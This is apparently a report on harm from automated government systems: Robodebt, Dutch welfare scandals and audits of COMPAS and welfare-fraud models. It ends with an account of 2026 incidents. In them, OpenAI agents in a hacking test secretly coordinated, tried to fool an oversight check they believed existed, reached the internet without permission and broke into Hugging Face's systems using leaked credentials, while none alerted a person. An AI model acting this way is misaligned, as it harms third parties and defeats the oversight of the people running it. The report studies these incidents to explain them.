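Officials proposed Robodebt when a new government had made cutting the deficit a priority. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with it. In a February 2015 briefing paper, officials told ministers that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that officials should develop the plan and pursue the necessary changes.

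By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal said that no new law was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme, which was the main part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Holmes found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that the need for new law had disappeared.

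The damage became public within months of the online launch. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, told the minister for human services that averaging was producing false debts. Newspapers reported that families were receiving demands at Christmas and that a young man had killed himself. Ministers responded by attacking the critics.

Holmes also described how each of the usual checks on government failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, and the social services department gave him new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When he pressed for older advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning with a false account of how they had since dealt with it. The Ombudsman reported that the debts were accurate, and ministers used his report to answer complaints.

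Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The human services department complied with each ruling but kept averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 a law firm advised the social services department in a draft that the practice was unlawful, but that department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

In 2019 two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. The human services department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. It gave up only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the minister announced that officials would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

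The department's conduct fits the explanation that such harm lasts because the people harmed cannot easily make decision-makers face consequences. Anyone who reached the tribunal could get their own debt corrected, but most people never understood the calculation well enough to appeal. The case fits Young's idea of structural injustice less well, because structural injustice can occur without anyone doing wrong. Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, so particular people were also at fault.

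### Repayments and corruption findings

In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and to cancel debts worth $1.751 billion. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* reports that the scheme made demands on 526,000 people and cost the state $565.2 million instead of saving $1.7 billion. It describes them all as owing nothing, whereas Holmes accepted that some recipients had been overpaid. Nobody knows how many of those debts were large enough to be worth collecting.

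Compensation took much longer than refunds. The first class action settlement distributed about $112 million in 2022, and more than half of the recipients got less than $300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The claimants' lawyers appealed, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at $475 million. When the government announced the deal, the attorney-general said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*.

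Holmes had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter, which is now public. The commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people had not (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell of the human services department had intentionally misled the other department's officers while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

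### A scandal without machine learning

Robodebt's software divided one number by another and followed fixed rules. It did not learn from past cases. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun as saying that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system".

The Robodebt case supports critics who locate harm in institutions. Neither a ban on machine learning nor research on aligning advanced AI would have protected anyone from it. The scheme caused harm because politicians wanted savings, officials concealed legal advice, and recipients had to disprove the state's claims. Holmes recorded that welfare fraud was tiny, and she blamed politicians of both main parties for suggesting otherwise.

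But Robodebt is a difficult case for critics who think machine learning is what makes such institutions dangerous, because it did not use machine learning. The location claim is about harm from machine learning, so Robodebt is not an example of that harm. McQuillan counts Australia's welfare system among his cases of algorithmic violence, yet his argument about the mathematics of neural networks cannot explain a scheme that did not use one. Robodebt shows how much harm a benefit agency can do with arithmetic, and critics need other evidence to show that machine learning makes the agency worse.

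Automation did remove two safeguards. Officers who had to read each file could make only so many mistakes in a year, and they might notice that a man had lost his job in December. A machine-learning system that replaced the officers would remove the same safeguards, and it could also make errors that are harder to find. Anyone who knows the method can check Robodebt's calculation by hand, yet the government took three years from the online launch to abandon it.

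Part of the problem was that the department used average income in place of income in a particular fortnight, much as the hospital used past spending in place of need. Someone could reasonably call this misalignment, since the software did not measure what the law required. But lawyers had identified the gap before the scheme began, so officials would have learned nothing new from a better diagnosis of the software. The department could already fix the problem by asking employers for detailed pay records, but that took staff time, and the department wanted to save money on staff.

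### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and later checks whether the family was entitled to it. During the 2010s the office wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded sums far out of proportion to their mistakes.

A committee of eight members of the lower house of parliament, each from a different party or group, investigated in 2020 and questioned witnesses under oath. Its chair, Chris van Dam, presented the committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), on 17 December, less than six months after the committee began work (Van Dam, 2020).

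Most of the financial damage came from the way the office applied the law. Parents had to cover part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid the full bill, the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs 12,000 euros, a family receives an allowance of 10,000, and the parents can prove that they paid all but 500 euros of the bill. A proportional rule would reduce the allowance by the same share as the unproven part of the bill, so the family would repay about 417 euros. The office demanded all 10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

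Parents also had to prove that they had done nothing wrong, and the office often didn't tell them which document was missing. Jaap Uijlenbroek ran the tax authority from 2017 to 2020. In his written statement to the committee (*Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, 2020), he said that the office sometimes reclaimed tens of thousands of euros, which drove families into poverty and strained relationships.

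Unlike Robodebt, this scandal involved machine learning. From 2013 the benefits office used a risk-classification model that learned from earlier applications and scored each new one. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It ruled that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data.

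Officials used the model to help decide whom to check. It was not the reason a family could lose 10,000 euros over a missing 500, or the reason parents had to prove their innocence. Officials also found families in other ways. For example, they investigated a childcare agency they suspected of fraud and stopped the allowances of the parents who used it. If the office had chosen applications at random, the law would have ruined different families, selected with less discrimination. If it had kept the model but applied a proportional rule, the family in the example would have faced an intrusive check and a bill for 417 euros.

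The law and the burden of proof therefore explain most of the financial harm to each family, while the model helps to explain which families suffered it. Discrimination is a serious wrong in itself, and the office chose to use citizenship as an indicator. Blaming "the algorithm" for the whole scandal still overstates its role. How often such models make mistakes, and about whom, is a question for statistical audits.

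In March 2017 a legal adviser in the Dutch benefits office wrote that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her managers did not act on her advice. The Dutch ombudsman publicly criticised the treatment of the same group that August. A few months earlier, Australian officials had deceived their own Ombudsman into clearing Robodebt. The Dutch report was accurate, but the parents still waited years for relief.

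In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), two members of the government acknowledged that the committee held legislators and judges responsible as well as the benefits office. They told parliament that many of the parents had never had a chance. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, adds the Cabinet and two ministries to those held responsible and cites overheated political pressure to fight fraud.

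On 15 January 2021 the Cabinet resigned and sent parliament its formal response and compensation plans, both listed in the Eerste Kamer's *Toelichting Catshuisregeling Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021). The government promised each wronged parent at least 30,000 euros, but officials were still working through claims in 2025. A second parliamentary inquiry, with a broader remit, warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could happen again.

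### The SyRI judgment

The Hague District Court ruled on another Dutch anti-fraud system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), in February 2020, ten months before the childcare committee reported. SyRI was used to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

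A group of public bodies could ask the ministry to run a SyRI project, usually in a particular neighbourhood. The system linked their records, including those on work, tax, housing and debts. As the Asser Institute (2020) explains, it then applied risk models to the data and produced "risk alerts". An alert marked someone as worth investigating but did not by itself stop a payment. The local authority or agency that received it decided what to do.

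The claimants included human rights lawyers, privacy groups, a national council for people on benefits and two private individuals. According to The Hague District Court's judgment, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), they asked the judges to stop all use of SyRI, while the state argued that the law already contained enough privacy safeguards. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, supported the claimants. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes his warning that SyRI threatened human rights "in particular for the poorest in society".

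The case depended on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these for a good enough reason. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they had to weigh it against the loss of privacy. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* reports that they found the law struck the wrong balance. The state had to stop using SyRI.

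Secrecy was the main problem. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared that fraudsters would adapt to them. People did not learn that officials had searched their records, and nobody outside government could check whether the model was biased against poor or immigrant neighbourhoods. The claimants thought SyRI might use self-learning techniques, while the state said it only compared existing data. The judges could not tell who was right without seeing the model, but they still ruled against the legislation.

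Robodebt used no machine learning, the childcare office used some, and SyRI may or may not have. In all three cases, an agency kept its reasoning from the people it investigated. This supports the idea that how an institution treats people matters most, whatever software it uses. It also suggests that secrecy about software can hide whether machine learning contributes to the harm.

The SyRI case is much weaker evidence of how much harm was done than the other cases are. The judges ruled on the legislation and found a breach of rights and a risk of discrimination. They did not have to count any honest people SyRI had flagged or any money lost. Someone who cares mainly about hardship could agree with the ruling and still think SyRI did little damage.

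The SyRI judgment shows an advantage of challenging a whole law. Australia's human services department could recalculate one woman's debt and hope that this would end her case. Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the public, so the Dutch state could not end the SyRI case by correcting a single file. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch senate passed a new law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", on sharing data between public bodies and private partners.

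### Reforms and what remains secret

In Australia, Holmes's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, two of them about automated decisions. It recommended a consistent legal framework that would require much of the openness the Dutch court found lacking. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems, including for fairness and bias.

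In October 2025 the Australian information commissioner's office reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, only four disclosed that they did so. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming whether they made them, and ten did not mention them. One regulator stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, while a computer program was calculating the fees in its online portal. The statement may have been true, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but the public learned little from it about what the agency automated. Similarly, a law that applied only to AI would not cover another scheme like Robodebt.

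Experts disagree about whether the reforms go far enough. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations in 2026 because it thought existing measures would prevent the same corrupt conduct. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced an important appeal, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. Both could be right, since a rule requiring officials to disclose legal advice can prevent a deception without making a government less eager to cut benefits.

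Holmes thought that preventing another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day". This comes close to Horkheimer's view that abuses follow from the way a society is organised. But she recommended changes as modest as bringing back a six-year limit on recovering old debts, and did not conclude that only a transformed society could help.

### What inquiries leave out

Because inquiries follow scandals, they cannot show whether Robodebt was typical. Finding out would require knowing which agencies automate decisions, but the information commissioner's review found that most agencies do not say whether they do.

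Inquiries also lack a comparison group. Holmes described the department's older method in detail, and it was plainly fairer, but she could not run both methods on the same people to compare the number of false debts. Dutch officials who chose every file by hand might have discriminated as much as the model did, or more, so the childcare inquiry cannot show what difference machine learning made.

An inquiry's remit also affects whom it blames. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government told Holmes to find out who started the scheme, how and why, and how officials handled warnings and complaints. She therefore described failures by ministers, departments, lawyers and watchdogs. The anti-corruption investigators looked at much of the same history but had to decide whether six named people had been corrupt, and they found against two. The Dutch committee blamed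 whole branches of the state. The judges in the SyRI case had to decide whether legislation was lawful, so they did not single out any official. None of these bodies had to compare the harm done by benefit offices with the harm done by AI companies, criminals or anyone else.

Even strong legal powers have limits. Holmes often had to reconstruct events from emails and briefing papers because direct evidence was scarce. Investigators can force witnesses to answer questions, but the law then prevents prosecutors from using those answers against them, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because too little admissible evidence remained to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, according to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). The commission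 held its hearings in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argues that it set the bar for public hearings too high and accepted implausible accounts from senior figures.

These limits hardly affect the central findings about Robodebt. Documents show that lawyers had warned of the problem before the scheme began, and the government conceded in court that averaged income could not prove a debt. The limits matter much more when critics generalise from a few scandals to all machine learning.

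## What statistical audits of deployed models found

Inquiries and courts could not say how often a machine-learning model picks out the wrong person, but statistical auditors can sometimes measure it.

### How an outsider audits a model

An auditor needs either the model itself or a record of whom it flagged and what happened to those people afterwards. Agencies often refuse to release either, so getting access can take years.

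An auditor with a record of outcomes can count the model's mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of a benefit agency's 100,000 recipients commit fraud, and the agency's model catches 80 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

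Only about 14 percent of the people flagged are guilty (1,600 out of 11,400). Honest recipients outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the base rate, meaning the share of recipients who commit fraud, were 20 percent, two-thirds of the people the same model flagged would be guilty.

People easily confuse two error rates in the table. The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the model flags, here 10 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are honest, here 86 percent. A manager who quotes the first figure and a claimant who quotes the second both describe the model correctly. To look for discrimination, the auditor draws up a separate table for each group, such as men and women, and compares the rates.

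An auditor with access to the model itself can also run an experiment. She takes a set of real records, changes only one entry in each, such as gender, and scores them again. Any change in a score must come from that entry. The same method works on a language model that summarises claimants' files for a caseworker, since the auditor can change the name on a file and compare the summaries. Error rates are harder to calculate for such a model because somebody first has to decide what counts as an error in a summary.

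### COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

COMPAS is commercial software that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, includes results for 7,214 defendants. It treats a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

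| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be flagged, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to go unflagged. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Defenders of COMPAS could point to the last row, which shows that flagged black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate.

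Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan soon proved that a model cannot be fair in all these ways at once if the groups have different base rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result independently. The version that fits the COMPAS table follows from counting people:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

where p is the share of a group who reoffend, v is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the model flags.

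Suppose a model catches 70 percent of reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people, and 70 percent of its flags are right in both.

- In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The model catches 350 of them and flags 500 people in all, so it wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 30 percent.
- In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The model catches 210 and flags 300 in all, so it wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who do not reoffend, or about 13 percent.

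The flags are equally reliable in both groups, yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. An engineer could equalise the false positive rates only by making the flags less reliable for one group or by flagging a different share of reoffenders in each group.

The proof means part of the dispute over COMPAS was about values, which further analysis could not have settled. But the proof takes the base rates as given. ProPublica counted arrests, since nobody has a record of all crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between the base rates of 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and COMPAS's flags may predict arrests equally well for black and white defendants without predicting crime equally well.

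ProPublica also found a base-rate problem in a separate score for violent crime, which is much rarer. Only 20 percent of the people the score marked as a risk went on to commit a violent offence.

Other parts of the analysis are less secure. ProPublica calculated that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a score of 5 or more than white defendants of the same sex and age group, with the same criminal history and later conduct. But it used only three age groups, and age was the strongest influence on the score. If COMPAS treats a 19-year-old very differently from a 24-year-old, a difference in age could look like a difference in race. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Including too many or too few reoffenders would distort the base rates and the reliability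 of flags more than the false positive rates, which concern only people who did not reoffend.

Courts kept using COMPAS after the criticism. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the scores at sentencing if they received a written warning about the software's limits and did not treat a score as decisive. Northpointe changed its name to Equivant the next year and kept selling the software.

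### A health model that predicted spending

The earlier example of a hospital that ranked patients by past spending has real counterparts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The researchers had access to the model's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicted, along with records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

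The model predicted each patient's costs for the coming year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several causes, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. Because of this lower spending, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the health system's cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients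 below it until this difference disappeared, which raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The team then trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring patients when a model predicted costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a model that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. When the paper appeared, they were working on a version for general use.

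Misalignment is the right word for this failure, as it was for the imagined hospital, and in this case a technical change removed most of the bias. Critics of that diagnosis can reply that unequal health care produced the gap in spending, and that a better target for the model does not close that gap.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Reporters at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, have tested several models that European welfare agencies use to decide whom to investigate. They got the most access to one in Rotterdam. The city gave them the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts instead, and the reporters found the individual records, without names, in the charts' source code.

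*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras et al., 2023) explains that the model scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined the results of 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions such as whether the recipient is a woman.

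The reporters varied one input at a time. For gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to cross the threshold for high risk. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to cross it as people with good Dutch.

Among the real people in the data, the high-risk group contained nearly 1.7 times as many parents as their numbers would suggest. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, that figure fell to 1.09, so most of the parents' disadvantage came from other traits that often go with having children, such as a past relationship. The disadvantages also added up. When the reporters turned everyone into a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they turned everyone into a single Dutch man.

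Without past investigation results, the reporters could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21 percent of cases, so the model might have found irregularities in about 32 percent of the people it flagged, and most of them would still have done nothing wrong. The model also relied on age more than on anything else, although its training data included only 52 people under 27.

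Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the reporters published. Outside auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results, according to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Rotterdam had already changed the inputs four times. It accepted the reporters' main findings and said it was working on a replacement.

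Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that people could have identified the biases before the city used the model, by examining the model's categories and the history of Dutch welfare. Inputs such as gender and fluency in Dutch were indeed an obvious warning. But the list of inputs alone would not have shown that parenthood itself had little effect and language had a large one.

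### Sweden's parental benefit model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents claiming benefit for staying at home with a sick child to investigate. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results of investigations but never saw the model. For three years the agency refused requests for information, including figures it had already published. The reporters eventually got their data from a supervisory body that had criticised the model in 2018.

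The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group made mistakes when the model played no part in the selection, a comparison that public inquiries lack.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* reports that the model flagged women more than 1.5 times as often as men, although women made no more mistakes in the random sample. Among people who had made no mistakes, women were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as men, people with a foreign background 2.4 times as likely as people with a Swedish background, and people without a degree more than three times as likely as graduates.

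For people with a foreign background, the measures conflict as they did for COMPAS. The model wrongly flagged them more often than people with a Swedish background, but its flags on them were right 1.2 times as often. The agency could not use this defence for women, because their base rate was no higher than men's and the flags on them were slightly less reliable.

The agency argued that wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It had also designed its own fairness test, which a model could pass even if it selected nearly four times as many women as men.

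The agency's definition of fraud was also questionable. Its caseworkers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of them. The agency counted an application as fraud if it had two or more such days, without asking whether the parent had meant to cheat. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been about 6 percent. The agency used the resulting estimates to justify its models and their secrecy.

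Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. According to its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the agency replied in September that it had withdrawn the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. Computer Weekly attributes the withdrawal to IMY's intervention. The timing is consistent with that, but the decision does not give the agency's reasons.

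### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam knew about these problems and tried to avoid them. They wanted a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. They also wanted it to be less biased than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published in 2025, describes how the city immediately gave reporters its code and documents and later ran tests for them on data it could not legally share.

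The model used 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Its design let people see how each input affected the score. The city first tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and officials re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city measured bias by the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flagged, and by that measure the first version was biased against migrants. In one set of figures, the share was 17.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent for Dutch ones. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants, at 40 percent compared with 33 percent for non-Dutch applicants. The city kept its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

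To correct the bias, engineers gave more weight in training to past cases where officials had found a Western applicant worth investigating or had cleared a non-Western applicant. They gave less weight to cases with the opposite outcomes. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants but widened the gap between parents and everyone else.

The city then piloted the model on real applications in mid-2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November.

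Part of the problem was the model's threshold, which the city could have changed. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports thinks this was too low. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

The data seem to be the larger problem. In the training data, officials had judged more than half of the cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. Engineers had therefore trained the model on a very different population from the one it would score. The city also admitted that "worth investigating" was a subjective label. Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and some of it may be chance, because a short pilot produces only a limited number of mistakes in each group.

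Others objected to the model's purpose. For *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) interviewed Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for almost two years. He recalled nearly falling off his chair when he heard that the city planned to score every welfare application. Anyone who thinks it wrong to screen every applicant for suspicion would object just as much to a model that worked. The pilot cannot settle whether such screening is wrong, because the model failed by the city's own standards.

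A welfare office mostly has records of people its staff already suspected, so a model built to find suspects will usually start from skewed data. The office could get better data by investigating people at random, as Sweden did, but that would mean intruding on people it had no reason to suspect.

Amsterdam's officials tested the model before it could hurt anyone, let outsiders examine it, and stopped when it failed. This is a counterexample to the view that welfare offices will use machine learning carelessly, but it also challenges the view that careful engineering will solve the problem, because it was not enough here.

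### Whether people do any better

After the pilot, caseworkers again chose whom to investigate, and they also make biased mistakes. Before the pilot, the city had found that they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. The first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The corrected version looked fairer than the caseworkers until the city used it on real applications. The model replaced the caseworkers entirely during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two at that stage.

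In the American health study, Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased model. Doctors saw extra information about patients with scores above a certain level and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, which is not a meaningful difference, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. This weakens the Swedish agency's argument that a human decision at the end makes a biased selection harmless.

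The well-known study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of New York City bail hearings to train a model that predicted which defendants would fail to return to court. In a simulation, judges who followed the model could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without any increase in missed court dates, and could also have reduced racial disparities. But the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and the simulation does not show how real judges would use its predictions.

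Critics of a model should therefore say what they want in its place. Returning to officials' judgment may bring back older forms of discrimination. Random selection treats groups equally, but it finds fewer problems per investigation than a model that predicts better than chance. A biased model also affects more people than one prejudiced caseworker does, because it is applied to every case in a city.

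### Questions that error rates leave open

The invented agency could equalise its errors between men and women and still wrongly flag 9,800 honest people. An auditor who measured only fairness between groups would pass the model. She could not say whether the agency should investigate so many people to catch 1,600 fraudsters, or whether it should stop people's payments while it investigates them. These are policy questions, and they remain even if the model's predictions improve.

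Auditors also have to treat the institution's own records as the truth. ProPublica relied on arrests, Amsterdam on officials' opinions and Sweden on caseworkers' findings of error. If an institution is biased in what it records, a model that matches those records will look accurate.

Some objections are not about errors. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research on benefit recipients who reject AI in welfare decisions. Offering them a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly. They may be mistaken about the risks, but a lower error rate would not satisfy someone who wants a person to hear their case.

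The audited systems do not represent all deployed systems. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give Lighthouse Reports so much access, and more secretive agencies may have worse models. Audits also tend to be late. The Swedish data were seven years old when the reporters published their analysis, and Rotterdam had already abandoned its model.

Mühlhoff's complaint about ethicists who end up serving the system they study also applies to auditors if they help an agency improve a model it should not have at all. But the Swedish agency withdrew its model within a year of the audit, and the reporters who tested the model had questioned both its error rates and the agency's whole account of fraud.

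## Incident reports on AI agents and the dispute over what they show

The models that auditors tested only scored people, and officials decided what to do with the scores. AI agents act on their own output, and in June and July 2026 agents at OpenAI did things that nobody at the company had asked for. Critics who call misalignment the wrong diagnosis are mostly concerned with systems that do what their owners want, so these incidents are the hardest recent evidence for them to explain.

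### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a closed environment to contain them. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness did not allow a break-in.

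*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a server set up to supply software. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

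Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they wrongly assumed that a second check of their work records would disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping that its files would show how the test was scored. OpenAI had never set up the second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

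According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the units that process data on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

These models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read what the agents wrote about the attack. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it", while another called the attack malicious and did not take part. A third agent asked the group whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering. No agent tried to alert a person, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered it.

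### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own report includes these:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and at about that time a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.
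- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software server. Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, made repairs, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents had not grasped how much the agents were communicating.

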